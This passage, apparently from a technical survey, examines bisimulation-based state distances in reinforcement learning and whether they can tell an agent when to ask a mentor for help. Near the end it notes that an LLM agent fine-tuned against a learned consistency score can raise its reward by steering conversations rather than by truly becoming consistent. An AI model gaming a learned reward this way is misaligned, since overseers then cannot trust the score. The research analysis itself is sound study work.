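A distance that covers all policies includes those that treat identical states differently. The states w and w′ are identical, and taking a once gives a reward of 1 in both, but the policy might then receive 1 on every step in w and nothing in w′. The all-policy distance between them is therefore 0.9 · 10 = 9, while their worst-case distance is 0. Even 9 is too small to bound the difference in state value, which is 10 if the policy takes a in w and b in w′ from the start. The guarantee compares the same action in both states, so it applies to state values only if the policy also chooses actions the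 same way in both.

Le Lan and colleagues order the distances from finest to coarsest. One distance is finer than another if states that are close enough under the first are always close under the second. The finest metric separates all states, and the coarsest separates none. The yes-or-no bisimulation relation is finer than the worst-case metric, which is finer than lax bisimulation. The all-policy distance is finer than the distance based on optimal action values. So is the worst-case metric, because it bounds the differences in those values.

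In the four-state example, the worst-case and all-policy distances between x and g are both 5. The distance based on optimal action values is only 1.4, because an optimal agent takes action a at most once more before moving on.

Neither the worst-case metric nor the all-policy distance is finer than the other. The states w and w′ are close only under the worst-case metric. For an example of the reverse, suppose that, whatever the agent does, one state gives a reward of 0.9 and leads to h, while another gives 0 and leads to a state that gives 1 and then leads to h. Both states have value 0.9 under every policy, so their all-policy distance is 0, but their worst-case distance is 1.8 because the rewards arrive at different times.

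Along with the ordering, Le Lan and colleagues list the values that each distance bounds. They say the π-bisimulation metric bounds differences in Q^π as well as V^π, but action b in x and y is a counterexample to the Q^π claim under the policy "always a".

Computing the all-policy distance exactly may be intractable. In a finite MDP, checking a finite set of extreme policies is enough, but that set can be very large. Le Lan and colleagues approximated the distance with 50 sampled policies. This approximation beat the worst-case metric at copying optimal action values to unknown states, but the distance based on optimal action values did even better. That is unsurprising, since that distance is computed from the same values being estimated.

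A sample can also miss the policy that exposes a hazard. Reaching the earlier trap takes four particular actions in a row. If each sampled policy chose its actions uniformly at random, all 50 would miss the trap about 99.5% of the time. Sampling extreme policies may do better, but the guarantee for every policy no longer holds.

### The 2025 revision

The revised bisimulation metric of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, still depends on the policy π. Under the policy "always a", the distance between x and y is 0. The metric's state-action version allows only one action that departs from the policy.

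The training loss fits the distance between state-action pairs to a target that includes the distance between the next states. The definition requires this state distance to be an average over the policy's actions, but no term in the loss enforces this. The learned distance may therefore not correspond to the current policy or any other specific policy.

The adjustable weight c on next states also changes the scale of the distance. When c rises from 0.5 to 0.9 during training, the distance between (x, b) and (y, b) also rises, even though the environment and policy stay the same. When Zhang and colleagues used the revision with MICo, c started at 0.5 and rose in all nine control tasks. With SimSR, it rose in some tasks and fell in others. A fixed distance threshold would be hard to interpret with either method.

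The revision improved scores. Zhang and colleagues added the original and revised versions of MICo and SimSR to DrQ-v2, an established algorithm for learning from images. The original versions each did worse than plain DrQ-v2 on seven of the nine tasks, while the revised MICo beat it on eight and the revised SimSR on all nine. On a difficult reaching task, the revision raised MICo's score from 307 to 963 and SimSR's from 95 to 857. But each MICo and SimSR result is an average of only three runs, and the DrQ-v2 scores came from another paper. The gains are evidence that the revision produces better representations for control, but they don't show that the distance remains valid when the policy changes.

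### Comparison of the distances

The table compares the distances. It gives the approximate work per round of exact computation with |S| states and |A| actions, except for the all-policy distance, which has no comparable round. The errors listed arise even when the agent knows the true transitions.

| Distance | Policies covered | Guarantee | Cost | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
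| π-bisimulation metric | One | Bounds differences in V^π | \|S\|⁵ | False familiarity for actions that π does not take |
| MICo distance | One | Bounds differences in V^π | \|S\|⁴ | The same, plus false alarms from randomness |
| Revised metric (2025) | One, after a free first action | Bounds differences in V^π and Q^π if c = γ | \|S\|⁴ | False familiarity for hazards that need two departures from π |
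| Worst-case bisimulation metric | No policy named; all actions compared | Bounds differences in Q∗ for the same action, and d^π if π acts alike in all states | \|S\|⁵ · \|A\| | False alarms from actions the agent will not take |
| Lax bisimulation metric | No policy named; all actions matched | Bounds differences in V∗ | \|S\|⁵ · \|A\|² | False familiarity if the agent copies an action by its name |
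| Conservative state-action discrepancy | No policy named; both copies share later actions | Bounds differences in Q∗ for any two actions | \|S\|⁴ · \|A\| | False alarms from later actions and from randomness |
| All-policy value difference | All | Bounds differences in Q^π for the same action under every π | Possibly intractable | False alarms between identical states |

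## Using the distance to decide when to ask for help

To turn a distance into a rule for deferring, the agent has to choose which policy the distance evaluates. Call that policy ρ. In each state s, the agent then does the following:

1. It works out what it plans to do.
2. It lists the stored states in which it has seen the result of ρ's action.
3. It finds the stored state t with the smallest distance d^ρ(s, t). That distance is the familiarity score.
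4. If the score exceeds a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it carries out its plan.

The agent needs step 2 because it has already visited y many times. If the record contained every visited state, y would be its own nearest neighbour at a π-bisimulation distance of 0, and the agent would never ask for help there.

If d^ρ(s, t) is at most ε, the value bound guarantees that following ρ from s is worth at least V^ρ(t) − ε. A low score therefore supports acting alone only if the plan in step 1 is to follow ρ.

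### Choosing the evaluated policy

The agent is in y and is considering action b, which it has tried only in x. The table shows what the distance between x and y guarantees about y, given the value of x, for four choices of ρ.

| Evaluated policy | Distance from y to x | Guarantee about y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old policy, always a | 0 | Taking a forever is worth at least 5 |
| New policy, b in both states | 9 | Taking b forever is worth at least 0 |
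| Mentor who always takes a | 0 | Handing control to the mentor is worth at least 5 |
| None (worst case over actions) | 9 | Acting optimally is worth at least 0 |

All four guarantees are true, but only the new policy's guarantee applies to what the agent plans to do. It is also exact, because taking b in y is worth 0. The old policy's distance is 0, so the agent can keep taking a without asking for help. With the worst-case distance, the agent would ask before taking b, but it would also ask before taking a if it had tried a only in x.

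An agent that trusts its mentor might measure distance under the mentor's policy. Closeness then shows that the mentor would do equally well in x and y, so the agent could hand over control in y or copy the mentor's action a. It gives no information about b, which this mentor never takes.

A more skilled mentor would take b in x and a in y. The distance between x and y would be 5, and the agent would ask for help at any threshold below 5. So the mentor's distance reflects a hazard only if the hazard affects what the mentor does or receives. If the mentor avoids b everywhere out of caution, the distance does not reflect the difference between x and y.

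A threshold on the distance alone also ignores whether the known state is good, like g, or worthless, like h. The agent could instead compute V^ρ(t) − d^ρ(s, t) for each stored state t and ask for help if the largest result is below an acceptable value. For the policy that takes b in both states, the result is 0 for x, g and h, so the agent asks. For the policy that takes b only in x, the largest result is at least 9 − 5 = 4. An agent that accepts any value of 4 or more would act alone, whereas a distance threshold of 1 could make it ask unnecessarily.

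### Repairs and what they cost

If the right policy to evaluate is the one the agent is about to follow, the agent must know something about that policy in advance. The table lists five ways to fix the rule.

| Repair | Main cost | Needs the outcome of b in y? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score the new policy before adopting it | A new distance computation for each policy considered | Yes |
| Score the state-action pair about to be executed | A record of pairs, and a choice of policy for later steps | Yes |
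| Limit each policy change | Slower learning | No, but it gives no warning about b |
| Recompute scores for stored states | Encoding the whole record again | Yes, if the new policy takes b in y |
| Allow for self-distance in a MICo threshold | A weaker value guarantee | Yes, if the evaluated policy ever takes b in y |

Scoring the new policy first gives the correct distance of 9, but only if the agent can fill in the missing transition. A learned model would supply a single guess for that transition. The agent would be safer computing the full range of distances consistent with what it knows and asking for help whenever the largest exceeds the threshold. How often it asks would then depend on how many possible transitions the agent can use the model to rule out.

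Scoring the pair (y, b) takes less computation if the agent will return to a known policy after one step. The state-action measure in the 2025 revision by Zhang and colleagues could provide this score. Under "always a", the distance from (x, b) to (y, b) is again 9, and the same transition is missing.

Limiting each policy change keeps old distances approximately valid, but an agent that takes b in y 1% of the time will still end up in h. The agent could also ask a mentor to decide whenever it randomly selects b in a state where it has never seen b's result. At 1%, it would ask about once every 100 steps in y. If the mentor takes a, the agent stays safe but still doesn't see what b does. It will therefore keep asking unless it treats the mentor's choice as evidence against b or asks the mentor to describe b's outcome.

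Recomputing scores matters even for states the agent knows well, because the distances between them change with the policy. If a neural network produces the embeddings, an update can also rotate them all together. This preserves the distances between current embeddings, but makes the distances between saved embeddings and new ones wrong. The agent therefore has to store the original observations and encode them again. For a million states, that means encoding the equivalent of about 7,800 training batches of 128. Using a smaller set of representative states would take less computation, but might leave out the only one that resembles the present state.

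The last repair addresses the MICo distance's habit of making known states look unfamiliar. Instead of a fixed threshold, the agent can ask when

U(s, t) > ε + ½ · (U(s, s) + U(t, t))

This is the same as applying the threshold ε to the reduced distance. With ε = 1 and b taken 10% of the time, the agent no longer asks in x, where the score is 1.73 and the limit is 2.73. It still asks in y, where the score is 4.74 and the limit is about 2.57. But when the score is within the limit, the values can now differ by as much as the limit instead of by at most 1. At an exploration rate of 1%, the distance between x and y is 0.83, so the agent doesn't ask in y with or without the repair.

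Before trusting a low score, the agent can check that ρ gives the proposed action a reasonable probability in the present state, which doesn't require knowing what b does. The policy "always a" gives b zero probability, so the score contains no information about b and the agent should ask regardless. This check prevents false familiarity, but it makes the agent ignore the distance and ask about every action that ρ leaves out, even in an exact copy of x.

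### What theories of asking for help require

Plaut and colleagues' asking rule counts only stored states where the mentor chose the proposed action. If the mentor always takes a, there are no such states for b, so the agent asks before taking b in y, even if the distance between x and y is 0.

The guarantee also needs local generalization, which means that an agent copying the mentor's action from a nearby state loses at most a constant L times the distance between the two states. The π-bisimulation metric for the mentor's policy doesn't satisfy this condition. If the mentor stays put both in x and in the version of y with its action names swapped, the two states are at distance 0, but copying a from x loses 5, which is more than L · 0 for any L. The MICo distance fails in the same way because nothing in this example is random.

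Adding a state-action distance fixes this. Suppose the mentor's policy m is deterministic and takes action u in the stored state t. Let the payoff of an action be its value if the mentor takes over afterwards. The loss from copying u in the present state s is V^m(s) − Q^m(s, u). Since V^m(t) = Q^m(t, u), this loss equals

[V^m(s) − V^m(t)] + [Q^m(t, u) − Q^m(s, u)]

The state distance under m bounds the first bracket, and the state-action distance between (t, u) and (s, u) bounds the second, so their sum satisfies local generalization with L = 1. For x and the swapped state, the state distance is 0 and the state-action distance for a is 0.5 + 0.9 · 5 = 5, which equals the loss.

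If the mentor's policy stays the same, this combination also lets the agent keep improving its own policy without changing the exact distances, so its scores for stored states remain valid. The drawback is that the agent acts alone only when it can copy the mentor. It also has to know the result of u in s before acting. In a state it has never visited, it must therefore rely on a model or an encoding that someone has reason to trust, as the theory already assumes.

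The limit on the number of questions also depends on each question making the surrounding states familiar. With the MICo distance, this can fail when the mentor acts at random, because a state's distance to itself can then exceed the threshold no matter how often the mentor has answered there. The π-bisimulation metric avoids this problem because every state's distance to itself is zero.

Cohen and Hutter's 2020 paper *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* describes an agent that needs no similarity measure. The agent keeps a set of plausible models of the world and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. At each step, it may defer to a mentor instead. Under assumptions about the models, it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero.

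In y, this agent might consider one model in which b leads to g and another in which it leads to h. In the worse model, b is worth 0, so the agent would prefer a, which is worth 5 in both. It could apply the same idea to a behavioural distance by computing the distance for its planned policy in each plausible model and asking for help if the largest exceeded the threshold. For the policy that takes b in both x and y, the two models give distances of 0 and 9. The agent can use this rule without knowing the outcome of b, as long as it hasn't dismissed the model that contains h. The difficulty is then in choosing which models to keep, rather than which distance to use.

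### Evidence from exploration bonuses

None of the experiments described so far used the π-bisimulation metric or the MICo distance to trigger a request for help. The closest evidence comes from exploration bonuses, where an agent receives extra reward for moving to states that are new according to a behavioural distance. An agent that defers would use the same signal to decide when to stop and ask for help.

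Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Potential-based Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Inverse Dynamic Bisimulation Metric*, measure how far each state is from the initial state. Their method, LIBERTY, adds a term to the π-bisimulation metric. A separate network, called an inverse-dynamics model, predicts which action led from one state to the next, and the added term is the difference between its predictions for two states. Without this term, an agent playing a video game could earn large bonuses for doing nothing useful while monsters move randomly.

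Let Φ(s) be the distance from the initial state to s. The agent gets a bonus of γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. If Φ stays fixed, the discounted bonuses along any endless path add up to a value that depends only on the starting state. The bonuses can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

In the four-state example under "always a", leaving out the action term, g is 5 away from x and h is 5 away from y. An agent that starts in x earns a bonus of 0.9 · 5 = 4.5 for moving to g, and one that starts in y earns the same for moving to h, because the distance measures how much changes, whether for better or worse. Either agent then loses 0.5 on every later step, which cancels the 4.5 over time.

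Wang and colleagues tested LIBERTY on six simulated robots that received their accumulated reward only at intervals. With intervals of 10 and 40 steps, LIBERTY scored highest in 9 of 12 cases. Much of this advantage came from the action term. On the HalfCheetah robot with an interval of 10, removing the term reduced the score from 2,973 to 1,783. Without it, the π-bisimulation bonus did worse on four of the six robots than RIDE, an earlier bonus based on ordinary distance between embeddings.

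Their convergence theorem assumes that the policy is "continuously improving" until it is optimal, so it covers what the distance converges to, but not how reliable the distance is before then. They also argue that a state's distance from the initial state approximates its absolute optimal value. This does not hold in general. In the four-state example, h is at least 9 away from x under the optimal policy, but the value of h is 0.

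Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Effective Metric-Based Exploration Bonus*, identify several weaknesses in LIBERTY. LIBERTY replaces the Wasserstein distance with an order-2 version that is easier to compute, so its theory no longer holds if the policy or the transitions are random. It also averages differences between sampled rewards, which loosens the value bound. In their tests, LIBERTY succeeded 73% of the time on robot-arm tasks and 13% in photorealistic buildings. It scored 0 on the Key Corridor task in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds that change from episode to episode.

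Their replacement, EME, draws next states independently, as MICo does, and adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's action probabilities in the two states. The bonus is the distance between one state and the next, multiplied by a factor that depends on how much an ensemble of reward models disagrees. The models tend to disagree where they have little data, so this factor gives some indication of the agent's experience, which the distance doesn't measure.

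Including the policy's action probabilities makes the distance even more sensitive to policy changes. If the policy takes a 99% of the time in x and 1% of the time in its exact copy x′, the new term alone adds about 4.05 to their distance at γ = 0.9, even though the two states have the same rewards and transitions. The divergence also depends on the order of the states. It is 0.37 in one direction and 0.51 in the other between a state where the policy takes b 10% of the time and one where it takes b half the time. Under "always a", the term is 0 for x and y, so it doesn't help reveal the hazard.

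The ensemble might also miss the hazard, because the hazard lies in the transition and the models predict only immediate reward. Action b gives an immediate reward of 0 in both x and y, so models trained on b in x could all predict 0 in y and agree completely.

Wang and colleagues also use the ensemble's disagreement to correct for random rewards when they train the distance. But this disagreement doesn't measure variation caused by the policy. Under the 10% policy, the reward in x varies however much data the agent has, while well-trained models would agree about the reward for each action. The correction then disappears, and the average reward difference between x and y is 0.09 instead of the correct 0, the same error as in MICo's sampled updates.

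EME performed well as an exploration method. One MiniGrid test added a "noisy TV", a set of blocks that change colour at every step and can occupy a novelty-seeking agent forever. In a maze with obstructed doors, EME's score averaged 0.95 over five runs both with and without the distraction, while LIBERTY's average fell from 0.93 to 0.51. An agent that defers to a mentor needs the same robustness, because random colour changes should not make it ask for help at every step.

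A more worrying result for deference is that performance declined when Wang and colleagues applied EME to embeddings from a bisimulation-based encoder. They explain that such embeddings are very compact, so as the encoder converges, states look increasingly alike and the bonus quickly approaches zero. A deferring agent that relied on this bonus would then stop asking for help because its representation had dropped distinctions between states, even if it had gained no relevant experience.

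Liang and colleagues try to prevent this kind of collapse in their 2026 method, TEB, which measures distance from an average over a batch of experience. They replace the true rewards in the metric with random draws from a learned prediction. The draws vary even where every true reward is zero, so the distances stay positive.

That keeps states apart without showing which ones are alike. Suppose all true rewards are zero and the predictions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ in every state. Two independent draws differ by 2σ/√π on average, or about 1.13σ. The exact solution puts every pair of states at distance 1.13σ/(1 − γ), including a state paired with itself. At γ = 0.9 and σ = 0.1, this distance is 1.13, so an agent with a threshold of 1 would always ask for help. If σ fell to 0.05, the distance would be 0.56 and the agent would never ask. Useful differences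 between distances must come from something else, such as predictions whose mean or standard deviation differs between states.

TEB had the highest success rate on five of six robot-arm tasks with camera images and rare rewards, and was narrowly beaten on the sixth, though each result comes from only three runs. Its best success rate at pushing an object back was 98.4%, compared with 65.0% for the next-best method. In a separate comparison, measuring novelty from the batch average worked better than measuring it from the initial state, as LIBERTY does.

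In mazes without reward, TEB also visited more of the map than its competitors, covering 87% of one layout compared with 71% for the next-best method. But these tests are weaker evidence for a behavioural distance. Liang and colleagues gave the agent its two coordinates directly and did not train a representation. With no rewards to predict, the bonus depends largely on the geometric distance between the predicted next position and the average position in the batch.

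The theorems behind TEB assume a fixed policy, but the algorithm keeps updating both the policy and the metric from a buffer of 200,000 transitions. The proof that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged also assumes that Φ is a fixed function of the state, whereas in the algorithm Φ changes as the networks learn and depends on the action taken. The experiments show that exploration can work despite these gaps, but not how accurate the distances are after a policy change.

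### Why a good bonus can be a poor reason to act alone

An explorer can tolerate inaccurate distances because it gets more chances. If it mistakes a new state for a familiar one, it misses a bonus but may find the state later, and the opposite mistake wastes some steps. Even a fatal mistake usually loses only the rest of an episode. In TEB's robot-arm experiments, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and training lasts at least a million, so one ruined episode is at most 0.1% of training.

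In the four-state example, an agent that enters h loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards and cannot use what it learns from the mistake. An explorer is also judged by how much of the map it covers, and can still cover 99% if it overlooks 1% of states, whereas a deferring agent has to avoid every hazard. If it passes through 100 states, each with an independent 1% chance of containing a hazard that its distance does not reveal, it has only a 37% chance of meeting none.

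A direct test of deference would therefore need an environment with traps and no resets. The experimenters would let the agent try an action in some states, then change its policy so that it proposes that action in other states, and count the unnecessary questions and the traps it enters without asking. Luo and colleagues' definition of perfect denoising is a useful starting point. It requires an encoder to give the same representation to two observations of the same underlying state and different representations to observations of different states. For deference, the requirement to distinguish different states matters most when the states differ only under an action the policy has not yet taken.

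### A consistency score for language-model agents

*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses the MICo self-distance to predict how differently an agent built on a large language model will behave if it runs twice from the same point in a conversation. A state is the full history of messages and tool results. Another language model compares the actions from the two runs and scores their disagreement as 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. The self-distance is the expected sum of these disagreements over the rest of the conversation, discounted with γ = 0.8.

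The probability that two independently sampled next actions contradict each other is at most the score U. If U is below ¼, one group of equivalent actions has a probability of at least 1 − 2U. For example, at U = 0.1, the agent chooses an action from that group at least 80% of the time.

This could be a useful signal for asking, because a trained network computes it at each turn without running the agent again. A high score would indicate that the agent is undecided, much like a low score in Chernova and Veloso's confidence test. But the paper uses the score to measure and improve consistency, not to trigger requests for help. The score also does not measure familiarity, because it compares a state with itself and uses no record of experience.

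The score also doesn't measure outcomes. In the four-state example, suppose the agent takes b 10% of the time in x and y and always takes a in g and h, and that a and b count as contradictory. The score is then about 0.66 in both x and y, because the action probabilities are the same in both. If the agent always takes b in x and y, the score is 0 in both, even though b leads to h in y. The score can also be high when the differences don't matter. In an example from Abichandani and colleagues, one run books a hotel and then a flight, and another books them in the opposite order. Both end with the same confirmation, but their actions contradict each other at each of the first two steps, so the total disagreement is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8.

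Abichandani and colleagues fine-tuned small language models to reduce the score, then measured how much the models' progress on tasks varied over eight runs. On ToolSandbox, a test of tool use, the relative variation for a model with 3 billion parameters fell from 0.90 to 0.44. On τ²-bench, a simulation of airline customer service, it rose from 0.78 to 0.89 for a model with 7 billion parameters. They warn that consistency does not imply correctness. On one of the airline tasks, average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125, partly because the agent failed more consistently.

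The policy changes during this experiment too. The scoring network is trained on conversations produced by the original agent, and its score is then used as the reward for fine-tuning that agent. The network's only input is the conversation history, so without retraining it gives a history the same score even if the agent would now respond differently. Fine-tuning can therefore raise the reward only by steering conversations towards histories where the original agent was consistent.

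Abichandani and colleagues checked the result by rerunning the 7-billion-parameter agents and comparing their actions directly. Measured disagreement fell from 0.672 to 0.317 on ToolSandbox but barely changed on τ²-bench, from 0.873 to 0.875, so a score learned under the old policy was a useful guide to better consistency on only one of the two benchmarks. The agents did not collapse into useless but consistent answers, which they attribute partly to starting with a competent agent and changing its behaviour only locally. An agent considering b in y for the first time is making a larger change, and its consistency score would be lowest if it were completely committed to the mistake.
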